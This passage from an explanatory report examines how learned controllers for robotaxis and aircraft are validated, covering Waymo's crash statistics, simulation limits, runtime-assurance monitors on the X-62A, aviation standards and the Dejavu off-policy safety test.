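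Quinn Emanuel found no intention to deceive regulators and blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude, as Axios reported in *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). That conclusion deserves some caution because the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, did not interview the regulators, and could not establish which video the Department of Motor Vehicles had been shown. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) also notes that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover General Motors' own.

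Disclosure affects the statistics as well as public trust, because regulators who cannot inspect a car's recordings depend on the company to report every failure.

### Replayed, reconstructed and invented roads

The simplest use of simulation is to replay a recorded event with different software, or to change some details and see whether the car still copes, as Volvo did with its 20 versions of the Tempe crash. Uber also replayed the crash, and its software from September 2018 recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This shows that Uber had corrected the fault, but it is weaker evidence about other crashes, because its engineers already knew which one they had to prevent.

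Replays have the same weakness for cars as for video streaming. A recorded driver does not respond when the simulated car does something new. If the simulated car brakes earlier than the real one did, the recorded vehicle behind may hit it, although a real driver would have slowed down. Engineers can replace the recording with a model of human driving, but then the result depends on that model.

Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. The second result is better evidence of skill, because a car that keeps to the speed limit and has no drunk driver would avoid starting many of these conflicts. Neither result covers crashes that only a driverless car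 would cause. Records of human crashes would be unlikely to include anything like Cruise's 20-foot pullover, because most drivers would realise that they had hit someone.

In February 2026 Waymo introduced a simulator that can generate such events. The Waymo World Model builds on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's system for generating interactive worlds, and produces both camera images and lidar readings, which measure distance with laser light. Engineers can use written instructions to change the weather or add something the fleet has rarely encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant.

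Engineers have the least real data for checking the scenes in which they most need the simulator. So, as with the Veo simulations of robots, a generated failure that engineers can check on a test track is more useful than many scenes in which nothing goes wrong.

### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

Waymo's latest comparison covers its driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta up to June 2026. The rates below are per million miles.

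| Outcome of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Chance cannot explain so large a difference, even with a count as small as three. At the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, Waymo's rate would still produce about nine such crashes.

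Waymo counts every crash involving its cars, whoever was at fault, and takes its figures from reports that companies must send to NHTSA. The figures for human drivers come from police records for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary greatly within a city. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

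That last adjustment is uncertain, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The overall reduction depends both on how well the cars drive and on where they drive. Waymo's rate is similar in Phoenix and San Francisco, at 0.56 and 0.67, but the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco. The reduction is therefore 71% in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco.

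The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objects that Waymo has covered only a few thousandths of one per cent of the distance Americans drive in a year, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*. This is true but not a strong objection, because the precision of the comparison depends mainly on how many crashes Waymo's cars would be expected to have, and hardly at all on the fleet's share of national traffic.

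Another concern is that Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, which could lower their injury rate without making them safer. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that its airbags open whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes that set off airbags have fallen by as much as crashes that cause injuries, so empty seats probably don't explain most of the reduction in injury crashes.

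A better objection is that the average human driver is an easy standard to beat, because the human figures include people who were drunk or looking at their phones, and many who were driving old cars. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo partly addresses this by comparing Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims. But the comparison still includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Waymo says it cannot easily remove them because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

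The figures also combine many versions of the software. As with the cooling controller that engineers retrained daily, they are better evidence about how the company develops and releases software than about the version now on the road. Waymo approves new releases using a safety case rather than these figures. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by test results, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

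### School buses: a fault without a crash

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had driven past stopped buses about 20 times. Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars that December, after sending them an update. The district reported further violations after the update.

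None of these cars hit a child, so the fault did not appear in the injury statistics. A fleet can crash far less often than human drivers and still repeat a dangerous mistake that counting injuries will not reveal. The bus cameras and the people who checked their recordings were therefore an important part of the field test, although Waymo did not run them. The repeated violations also show that each software update needs to be checked on the road, however well it performed before release.

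### When the test resembles the training

A small study of stunt driving shows how much a success rate can depend on who chooses the test. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) examined a controller for the J-turn, in which a car reverses at speed, spins 180 degrees and drives off forwards. Engineers study such manoeuvres because steering can sometimes avoid a collision when braking cannot. The controller had succeeded 90.11% of the time in simulation, but always on dry asphalt and from the same starting state.

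The researchers tested the controller in 1,152 simulated trials that covered every combination of six settings, including the weather, how long the car waited before starting, and the speed and angle at which the controller moved to the next phase of the turn. A trial passed if the car finished within 10 degrees of a half-turn and was no longer spinning or sliding significantly. Only 195 trials (16.9%) passed.

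That figure probably makes the controller look worse than it is. The trials varied the speed and angle for changing phase, which are part of what the controller had learned, so many of them tested an altered controller rather than the original one on a different road. Six of the twelve combinations of these two settings never passed, while the best passed 56.2% of the time. Every trial with the shortest wait also failed, most likely because the simulated car, unlike a real one, started while still settling on its suspension after the software had placed it on the road.

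The comparison of scoring methods is more convincing. The simulator's built-in score measured the car's direction after the whole run and ignored whether the car was under control when the manoeuvre ended. One combination of settings scored highest on this measure, with 54.2% success. It never passed the stricter test, because the car stopped turning too early and drifted round to the correct direction only after the controller had finished. A team that tested with the same kind of score as the training objective would have chosen one of the worst combinations.

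The researchers then tried two J-turns with a real Mini Cooper in an empty car park, at a low speed that had appeared safe in simulation. Both succeeded, turning the car 179.3 and 170.7 degrees. Two successes prove little about reliability, since a controller that fails three times out of four would still succeed twice in a row about one time in 16. But the runs showed that the simulator predicted far larger sideways forces than the real car experienced, yet only about a tenth of the roll, although stronger sideways forces should make a car roll more. The simulator was usable for predicting direction but not force, so engineers have to establish a simulator's credibility separately for each quantity they rely on.

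### How the United Nations rules treat simulators

Regulators now face the same question whenever a manufacturer offers simulated results as evidence. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations writes technical rules that the European Union, Japan and many other countries use to approve new vehicles. Its first binding rules for automated driving, UN Regulation 157, took effect in January 2021 and covered cars that keep to their lane on motorways at up to 60 km/h. An amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h.

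For more capable systems, the forum's guidelines combine several kinds of evidence. Simulation covers many situations and variations on them. Track tests repeat selected situations with a real car and dummy pedestrians or vehicles, and provide measurements for checking the simulator. Tests on public roads show how the car copes with ordinary traffic. Assessors also audit the manufacturer's safety management, which was one of Uber's main weaknesses. After approval, the manufacturer must keep monitoring its cars and reporting problems, a requirement suited to finding faults like the one with school buses.

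A manufacturer that relies on simulation has to show that its simulator is credible. The guidelines divide this into five properties:

- **capability:** what the simulator can model, and the risks of relying on it
- **accuracy:** how closely its results match real measurements
- **correctness:** whether its data and algorithms are sound
- **usability:** whether the people who run it have the right training and procedures
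- **fitness for purpose:** whether it suits the system and the conditions under assessment

In January 2026 the forum's working party on automated vehicles approved a draft global regulation that follows this general approach, and sent it to the full forum for a vote in June. Under the draft, manufacturers would provide a safety case supported by all these kinds of evidence.

Accuracy is the easiest of the five properties to express as a number, but that number can be misleading. *Sim-to-real transfer and reality gap modeling in model predictive control* (2023) used two kinds of correlation to compare a path-following controller in simulation and in real traffic. The Pearson correlation can be perfect even when every simulated value is wrong. The second measure shifts one recording in time until it best matches the other, which hides a constant delay. In the traffic-signal experiments, delayed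 actions did more damage than any other mismatch. An assessor would therefore also need to see the simulator's errors in metres and seconds.

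## Aircraft: an independent monitor and backup controller

The factory brake that Uber disabled in its test cars was a simple system that could overrule a complicated one. Many aircraft engineers want learned controllers to fly only with such a system, and they base much of the safety case on it. They have little choice, because flight testing alone is impractical. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) note in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that commercial aviation has to control any dangerous failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing such a rate by flying alone would take three billion hours without a failure.

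### A simple program that guards a complicated one

The computer scientist Lui Sha described this approach in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". For example, suppose a very fast program for sorting lists is too complicated to prove correct. A short second program can check whether each result is complete and in order. If it isn't, an old, slow program that is known to be correct sorts the list again. The user always gets a correct list, and usually gets it quickly.

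Sha's design for controllers, the Simplex architecture, works in a similar way. A learned or otherwise unproven controller normally runs the process. A verified monitor watches the process, and a verified backup controller takes over before the process reaches a state the backup cannot handle. Crenshaw (2008), who wrote her dissertation under Sha, describes the result as combining the safety of one algorithm with the features of another. Engineers also use the term runtime assurance, which includes systems that correct a learned controller's commands without entirely replacing the controller.

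Another way to make a system reliable is to have several teams build different versions of it. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper, Foo says that splitting a budget among the teams can make the system either more or less reliable, depending on its design. Sha thought it more important to have a simple, reliable core that could keep the critical functions going.

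Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to verify the monitor and the backup again each time they change the learned controller. The same is true of the interlocks at Yokkaichi.

The US Air Force already uses this arrangement to protect human pilots, who take the place of the unverified controller. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a tight turn. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the Air Force had begun fitting less than two years earlier, then rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

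### The last safe moment to take over

A monitor cannot undo a dive, so it has to predict whether the aircraft will still be recoverable a moment later. The sorting program needs no such prediction because it can throw away a bad list before anyone uses it.

A system can be within its limits now and still be unable to avoid breaking them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 mph. It has not hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no limit at that moment, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the system will also stay within its limits in future.

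*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) defines the recoverable set, R, for a particular backup controller. If the backup takes over in any state in R, every later state will be within the limits. A backup that can turn or climb harder usually has a larger recoverable set.

The monitor uses this definition to decide when to switch controllers. Many times a second, it calculates which states the aircraft could reach by the next check if the learned controller stays in charge. The learned controller continues only if all of those states are in R. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately, while the aircraft is still in R. An aircraft that starts in R will never leave it, as long as the monitor's predictions are right.

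Suppose that an aircraft must stay above a certain floor. It is h metres above the floor and descending at v metres per second. The backup can reduce the rate of descent by a metres per second every second, but it takes τ seconds to respond, and the height reading may be too high by up to e metres. The backup can save the aircraft if the measured height satisfies

h ≥ v²/(2a) + vτ + e

If the aircraft is descending at 100 m/s and pulls up at 30 m/s², it loses 100²/(2 × 30), or about 167 metres, before it levels out. A half-second delay adds another 50 metres. The sensor may also be off by 20 metres, so the backup must act at a height of 237 metres. The table shows how this height changes with the assumptions.

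| Assumptions | Lost in the pull-up | Lost in the delay | Sensor error | Height needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull-up of 30 m/s² | 167 m | 50 m | 20 m | 237 m |
| Pull-up of only 20 m/s² | 250 m | 50 m | 20 m | 320 m |
| Pull-up of 30 m/s², but the learned controller steepens the dive by 10 m/s² during the delay | 184 m | 51 m | 20 m | 255 m |

The last row shows why the monitor has to allow for the worst thing the learned controller might do before the backup responds. The second row shows why the monitor needs an accurate estimate of what the aircraft can do. If the monitor's calculation uses 30 m/s² but a heavily loaded aircraft manages only 20 m/s², the backup will take over at 237 metres and the aircraft could pass through the floor still descending at 58 m/s.

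The protection therefore also depends on a model. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid if the real system differs significantly from the model, and they describe methods that allow for a range of possible behaviour. But this model is much smaller than a simulator for training a policy, and easier to test. It needs a few worst-case numbers, which test pilots can measure in flight. They can also check that the backup always recovers in time by diving repeatedly towards an imaginary floor set thousands of metres up, whereas no comparable set of trials could cover everything a learned controller might do.

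A real recovery is more complicated than the example because the aircraft may first have to roll upright, and the ground is seldom flat. For some tasks, engineers cannot verify any good backup in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that verification with checks during operation. The system carries out the learned controller's command only if it has checked that a plan from the backup controller will still reach safety afterwards. If the check fails, the system carries out the last plan that passed. In simulations, neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands flew groups of F-16s under this system without a collision. The safety proof still relies on the model used to check the plans.

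### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The best-known flight tests of learned controllers used the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. The US Air Force Test Pilot School has used this aircraft for more than two decades to evaluate flight control systems, and its computers can make it handle like other aircraft. DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's research agency, reported that teams from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory had flown different AI controllers on it.

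The developers first trained their controllers in simulation. DARPA had planned to test them next on small-scale aircraft, but went straight to the full-sized X-62A instead. The programme manager, Ryan Hefron, said this saved a year or more. It also made the protections on the X-62A more important, because a serious mistake in the small-scale tests would have destroyed only a small aircraft.

An automatic system of "safety trips" monitors more than 200 limits to keep the aircraft within a safe operating range. The Air Current reports that engineers proved this system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they upgraded the aircraft for machine learning in 2022. A safety pilot on board could also disconnect the AI. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place, machine learning had previously been prohibited because of the high risk and the lack of independent control.

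The X-62A's monitor already had a long record when the first learned controller arrived, which allowed very fast testing. An official quoted by AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, said the team could fly a controller, update it using the flight data and fly the new version within hours, without raising airworthiness problems. If the safety case had depended on the learned controller, every update would have required new evidence before the next flight.

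The same official said it was critical to fly the controllers to check how the aircraft differed from the simulator. Hefron said that the flights had shown some differences from the simulated results but no major problems. The public announcements don't include measurements of these differences, so they can't be compared with the errors published for the TCV plasma controllers. The tests are good evidence that a team can safely try learned controllers on a real fighter, but weaker evidence of how well simulation predicted the controllers' behaviour.

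Safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI during the later trials close to another aircraft. This is encouraging, but we can't tell from it how often the automatic trips intervened. Test pilots on short, demanding flights are also probably more attentive than Uber's lone operator was on a familiar route. The pilots on board bore much of the risk, but they were trained for it and knew what they were testing.

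In 2026 the Air Force extended the work to more tasks and more aircraft. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 AI-controlled runs over eight flights, in which the controllers used data from an infrared sensor. Even if none of these runs needed an intervention, they would rule out, at 95% confidence, only intervention rates above about one in ten. *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* (Bennet, 2026) describes two test programmes the school ran in parallel. The aircraft followed AI commands within limits the user set.

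The X-62A is the only aircraft of its kind, but DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI controller had also flown an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, with a person supervising. Stassis (2026) reports in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* that piloted flights of the converted aircraft had recently begun. More aircraft will produce flight data faster. But the X-62A's long record with its safety trips doesn't show that the protections on the converted F-16s work, so engineers have to show that separately.

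### What unnecessary takeovers cost

A designer who is unsure how hard the aircraft can pull up might choose the cautious threshold of 320 metres. If the aircraft can manage 30 m/s², the backup will often take control 83 metres too early. This reduces the learned controller's useful range and the information the test team gets.

When the backup takes over, the test no longer shows what the learned controller would have done. Suppose one learned controller would have pulled up by itself at 280 metres and another would have flown into the ground. If the backup takes over at 320 metres, their records look identical. Advisory mode had a similar weakness at the distillation column, because nobody learned what a rejected recommendation would have done. Engineers can record each takeover and simulate what the learned controller would have done next, but the sim-to-real gap can make the result wrong.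 A better test is to repeat the dive towards an imaginary floor high above the ground, with a lower takeover threshold.

A permissive monitor interrupts the learned controller less and lets the team see more of its behavior, but may act too late. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using test results to calibrate the thresholds. A team could start with pessimistic values and relax them as it measures the real delays and pull-ups. This order seems right, because wasting some flight time with an overly cautious threshold is better than risking the aircraft with an overly permissive one.

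Takeovers can also cause accidents. If the learned controller has just commanded a hard roll and the backup is designed to take over with the wings level, the sudden change may overload the aircraft or upset it further. As a rough example, suppose that without a monitor the learned controller would crash once in 10,000 hours, and that the monitor always detects the danger but also raises a false alarm every 100 hours. In 10,000 hours there will be about 101 takeovers, 100 of them unnecessary. If one takeover in 1,000 causes a crash, the expected number of crashes falls from 1 to about 0.1, but if one in 100 does, it stays at about 1 and the monitor brings no benefit.

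Control can also switch rapidly back and forth, which engineers call chattering. For example, the backup climbs to 238 metres and returns control, the learned controller dives again, and the backup takes over a moment later. A simple remedy is to return control only after the aircraft has climbed well above the threshold, perhaps to 300 metres.

Hobbs and colleagues describe another approach that avoids full takeovers where possible, using filters that change the learned controller's command by the smallest amount needed to keep the aircraft in the safe set. In the worked example, a filter would allow a descent of 100 m/s at 237 metres but only about 56 m/s at 100 metres, so it would slow the dive gradually. The flight is smoother, but the learned controller's own behaviour is harder to judge because the filter may be constantly making small corrections.

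### When stopping is not an option

An aeroplane cannot shut down safely in mid-air as many industrial plants can on the ground, although a small drone with several rotors may be able to land where it is. After pulling up, an aeroplane's backup controller may have to hold the aircraft level until the learned controller recovers or a pilot takes over. If neither happens, the backup has to be able to land before the fuel runs out. Each added task makes the backup more complicated and harder to verify, which weakens the main argument for having it.

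Dangers can also conflict. Pulling up to avoid the ground may put the aircraft in the path of another above it. A monitor that checks only for the ground will then trigger the wrong maneuver, so designers have to decide in advance which danger takes priority, or build a backup that can handle both.

Some failures affect the learned controller along with the monitor or backup controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If all three programs run on one computer and it crashes, the backup fails too. An altimeter that reads too high could cause the learned controller to dive and keep the monitor from detecting that the aircraft is too low.

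### What aviation standards ask for

The standards body ASTM International sets design requirements for runtime assurance, mainly for uncrewed aircraft, in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021). Designers following it set two limits. In the worked example, the outer limit is the floor, and the system has failed if the aircraft crosses it. The trigger threshold is 237 metres, the height at which the backup has to act.

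Designers also have to calculate the system's coverage. This is the set of conditions in which a monitor can detect the danger and a backup can deal with it. A monitor that detects icing adds nothing to the coverage if no backup can fly an iced aircraft. The aircraft may use the system only within its coverage. Other provisions deal with the problems described above:

- Designers must measure every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.
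- Switching between controllers must not cause harmful jolts, and designers should prevent chattering and set an acceptable rate of false alarms.
- The backup may use only data that the system has checked, for example by comparing one sensor with another.
- If several monitors can disagree, the system needs a rule for choosing between them.
- The system must detect and handle failures of the monitor, the switch and the backup.

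F3269 allows a person to act as the backup, which fits the safety pilot on the X-62A. It also tells designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed controller. This is sensible, because a poor controller would keep triggering the backup, and even a very reliable backup will fail if it has to act often enough.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious about the most critical functions. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, suggests monitoring a learned component's output and using a traditional backup system to recover. Where necessary, the developer must show that the backup is independent enough. The backup may cover the risk that remains when developers cannot fully explain a component or verify what it has learned, but it cannot make up for gaps in the safety assessment.

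For now, EASA accepts no machine-learning components at the highest levels of criticality, where a failure could cause a catastrophe or come close to it. It also rules out lowering the assurance level of any part of a learned component. This appears to prevent developers from using Simplex to let a less thoroughly verified controller perform a critical task with a strong backup. EASA says it will reconsider the restriction as experience grows.

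In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue of this guidance that adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the person responsible may be somewhere else or absent altogether. The agency had already proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* says a second proposal will apply them to particular areas of aviation. In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) still described both the third issue and the specifications as proposals, and warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

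According to an unofficial summary, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the proposed third issue includes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system would replace the person keeping watch. The proposal would also let developers gather evidence through "shadow operations". If the AI clearly made flying safer overall, they could lower the required assurance by one level, within firm limits and never for the most catastrophic failures.

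## A statistical test that approves a controller before it acts

The safety trips on the X-62A limit what a bad controller can do in flight. Engineers would rather know beforehand whether a controller is safe, but normally they have to run it to find out. Even methods that combine a few robot trials with many simulated ones need some real trials of the new policy. In November 2026, Tangri and Calliess proposed a test called Dejavu that needs none. A safe incumbent policy keeps running the process, and engineers use its records to estimate how a candidate policy from the simulator would have performed. Testing the candidate this way adds no risk for the people who depend on the plant. The candidate takes over only if the estimate, with a margin for chance, is below the safety limit.

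### Reweighting the incumbent's records

Suppose an incumbent opens a valve wide 20% of the time and slightly the rest of the time, choosing at random. A wide opening pushes the pressure over its limit one time in 10, and a slight opening one time in 100. The candidate would open the valve wide 40% of the time. The table shows what 1,000 openings under the incumbent would produce on average.

| Opening | Times chosen | Violations recorded | Weight | Violations after weighting |
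|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 200 | 20 | 40%/20% = 2 | 40 |
| Slight | 800 | 8 | 60%/80% = 0.75 | 6 |
| Total | 1,000 | 28 | | 46 |

The weight is the candidate's probability of taking an action divided by the incumbent's. The weighted total of 46 is exactly the number of violations the candidate would have caused on average. Calculating it requires no model of the plant, because a wide opening affects the pressure in the same way whichever policy chose it.

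In a longer run, each action affects what happens later, so the weights multiply. After step t the weight is

ρ_t = [π̃(a₀|s₀)/π(a₀|s₀)] × … × [π̃(a_t|s_t)/π(a_t|s_t)]

Here π(a|s) is the incumbent's probability of taking action a in situation s, and π̃(a|s) is the candidate's. The estimated cost of a recorded run is

X = Σ γᵗ × min(ρ_t, ρ_max) × c_t

where c_t is the cost at step t, γ gives later costs less weight, and ρ_max is a cap on the weight. Statisticians call this method importance sampling. If the cap never takes effect, the average of X over many runs equals the candidate's expected cost on the real process up to the end of the recording. Dejavu also adds the largest cost that could arise after that point.

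### Why the candidate has to resemble the incumbent

The table shows how quickly the weight grows if the candidate is slightly likelier than the incumbent to take every recorded action.

| Candidate's probability relative to the incumbent's | Weight after 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 times | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 1.05 times | 1.6 | 11 | 130 |
| 1.2 times | 6.2 | 9,100 | 83 million |

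A run with a weight of 9,100 counts as much as 9,100 runs with a weight of 1, so a single run can determine the whole estimate. In practice, the candidate controller will be more likely to take some recorded actions and less likely to take others, so many of the ratios cancel out. The average weight is always 1, but the spread of the weights grows with every step.

Tangri and Calliess set the cap at about 2.7. A candidate in the last row of the table would reach it at the sixth step, and two of their three benchmarks have runs of 1,000 steps. They therefore penalise the candidate during training for departing from the incumbent. Each approved candidate becomes the next incumbent, so a policy can still change a great deal through a series of small updates.

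Capping the weights makes the estimate more stable but can only lower it, which makes the candidate look safer than it is. The formal guarantee assumes that no weight exceeds the cap. Engineers can check this assumption by averaging the capped weights, because the average falls below 1 when the cap reduces any of them.

Capping the ratio at each step would be worse. With a cap of 1 per step, the average estimate could not exceed the incumbent's cost, so the test would miss any extra danger from the candidate.

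### A bound that stays valid however often anyone checks it

An ordinary 95% confidence bound is valid when engineers choose the amount of data in advance and check the bound once. If they check it after every batch and stop the first time the candidate passes, an unsafe candidate has many chances to pass by luck.

Dejavu uses a bound based on betting, which allows any number of checks. The software first divides each X by its largest possible value, so that the result, Y, lies between 0 and 1. Imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the true average of Y is below some value m. After run n the gambler's capital is

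K_n = K_{n−1} × [1 + λ_n(m − Y_n)]

A low cost increases the capital and a high one reduces it. The size of the bet, λ_n, may depend only on earlier runs and must be small enough that the capital never becomes negative.

If the true average is m or higher, the gambler has no advantage. By a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939, the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α times its starting value is then at most α, however long the game lasts. For α = 1.25%, the gambler has at most a one in 80 chance of ever multiplying the starting capital by 80.

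Values of m at which the gambler has reached 1/α are therefore too high to be plausible, and the lowest of them gives an upper bound on the candidate's expected cost. Scaled back to the original units, this bound is U_n. Engineers approve the candidate as soon as

U_n + (largest possible cost after the recording ends) ≤ ℓ

where ℓ is the safety limit. They can check after every run without raising the error rate. The software can also give up early when approval looks unlikely. It may discard a good candidate that way, but this does not make approval of an unsafe one any likelier.

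### An error budget for endless updates

A company that keeps improving its controller will run many such tests. If each had a 5% chance of approving an unsafe policy, the chance of at least one mistake could approach certainty. Tangri and Calliess instead fix a total budget α for the life of the system and divide it into shares that never add up to more than α:

share of incumbent k = α/[(k + 1)(k + 2)], for k = 0, 1, 2, …

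With a budget of 5%, the first shares are:

| Incumbent | Share | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Second | 0.83% | 3.33% |
| Third | 0.42% | 3.75% |
| Fourth | 0.25% | 4% |

Each share has to cover every candidate that engineers test while that incumbent is in use. Half of the first share, 1.25%, goes to the first candidate. The other half is kept for later candidates in case the first fails, with 0.63% for the next, 0.21% for the one after, and so on.

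With these shares alone, later tests would need ever stronger evidence. Dejavu avoids this by adding the allowance of a test that approves its candidate to that of the next incumbent's first test. This works because approving a safe policy does not use any of the allowance for error, while approving an unsafe one means the guarantee has already failed and later mistakes cannot make it fail again. When every first candidate passes, the allowances rise from 1.25% to 1.81% and 2.12%, and approach 3.2%.

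If a candidate fails the test, engineers can use the same records to test the next one. But they must not use those records, or the result of the failed test, to design the next candidate. This restriction is awkward because engineers would naturally respond to a failed test by looking at the data and correcting the simulator. They could presumably set aside separate records for that purpose, but they would then have to collect more.

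### A poor simulator costs data

The simulator produces the candidates but plays no part in the test. If it is badly wrong, most of its candidates will be unsafe or only just safe, and the test will refuse them or need more data. The average number of runs needed for approval is at least

2 ln(1/α) × (R − ℓ)/s

where α is now the allowance for this test, R is the largest possible value of X, and s is the margin between the candidate's true expected cost and the limit. The table applies the formula to the first test in one of Tangri and Calliess's benchmarks, where ℓ is 5, R is about 272 and α is 1.875%.

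| Candidate's true expected cost | Runs needed on average, at least |
|---|---|
| 0 | 420 |
| 2.5 | 850 |
| 4 | 2,100 |
| 4.9 | 21,000 |

If the simulator predicts a cost of 2.5 and the true cost is 4, approval takes at least two and a half times as many runs as the prediction implies. When results vary widely between runs, the data needed grow with the inverse square of the margin s, so halving the margin quadruples them. A candidate with a true cost above 5 will fail however much data engineers collect, except for the small allowed chance that the test approves it by mistake.

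By the same formula, approving a very different candidate would take far more runs. A candidate that never incurred a cost needs 420 runs at a cap of 2.7, but would need about 1.4 million if engineers raised the cap to 9,100 to accommodate a very different controller. If the candidate itself ran the process, about 150 runs would be enough, so avoiding the risk of running it nearly triples the data needed even at the lower cap.

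This much testing would be a serious obstacle at a slow plant. The chiller controller that Luo and colleagues tested in commercial buildings made a decision every five minutes, so a run of 1,000 steps would last three and a half days, and 420 runs would take four years.

### Three benchmark tests

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three standard problems, using a second simulation in place of the real system. They deliberately set up the training simulator to make policies look safer than they were.

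| Task | Cost limit | How the "real" version differed | "Real" steps used | Average capped weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot runs without exceeding 3.21 m/s | 5 | Motors 10 to 30% stronger, body up to 10% lighter | 9.57 million | 0.80 |
| Robot reaches a goal while avoiding 16 hazards | 8 | Stronger motors, less damping, commands one step late | 8.65 million | 0.92 |
| Agent crosses a frozen lake while avoiding icy tiles | 1.4 | Moves succeeded 30 to 40% of the time, against 50% in training | 0.80 million | 0.98 |

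They repeated each experiment 20 times with different random numbers. They allowed a 10% total chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy, made up of 7.5% for the tests and 2.5% for the possibility that the first incumbent was unsafe. Dejavu stayed within its guarantee on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. A standard algorithm that learned directly on the "real" system earned the most, but it often deployed policies that broke the cost limit.

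The results support the method, but they are a limited check of its guarantee. Even 20 repetitions without an unsafe policy would rule out only failure rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence. The capped weights are a bigger concern. All three averages are below 1, so the formal guarantee does not strictly cover these experiments. If the running robot's average of 0.80 applied at every step, the cap could hide a cost of up to 20, four times the limit. Tangri and Calliess measured the true cost of each deployed policy in separate runs, and those measurements are better evidence that the hidden costs were small.

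### Plants that do not fit the assumptions

The test would not work with a rule-based incumbent because its records, like the chiller plants' old logs, contain no data on actions it never tried. The estimate would leave out the cost of those actions, so a dangerous candidate could appear to have almost no cost. Engineers could see the problem because the average weight would fall far below 1, but they would still have no valid test.

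Engineers can solve this by making the incumbent vary its settings at random, as Lazic and colleagues did at Google, but they then have to show that the varied incumbent is safe too. Small variations also support only small changes to the policy. Human operators, such as those who ran the distillation column at Yokkaichi, are a further problem because nobody knows the exact probability that they would have chosen each valve setting.

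The method also assumes that runs are independent, start in similar conditions and take place on a process that does not drift. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many real systems run continuously while their behaviour changes. Video streaming fits these assumptions much better, since a service handles thousands of separate sessions a day. Tokamak discharges are separate too, but TCV's controller makes 10,000 decisions a second, so a tiny difference between two policies would compound into enormous weights.

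"Safe" here means a low expected cost. In the running task, a policy could stay within the speed limit in 19 runs out of 20 and break it throughout the other. Its cost would be 0 in each of the 19 runs and about 100 in the other, so it would average about 5 and count as safe.

An owner could instead count only disasters and set a very low limit, but the test would then need even more data than the 3/n rule requires. Suppose a run can contain at most one disaster and the limit is one disaster in 10,000 runs. At 95% confidence and with the same cap, approval would take about 160,000 runs without a disaster, compared with 30,000 if the candidate were running. A plant would therefore still need an interlock for rare accidents.

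### High-confidence policy improvement

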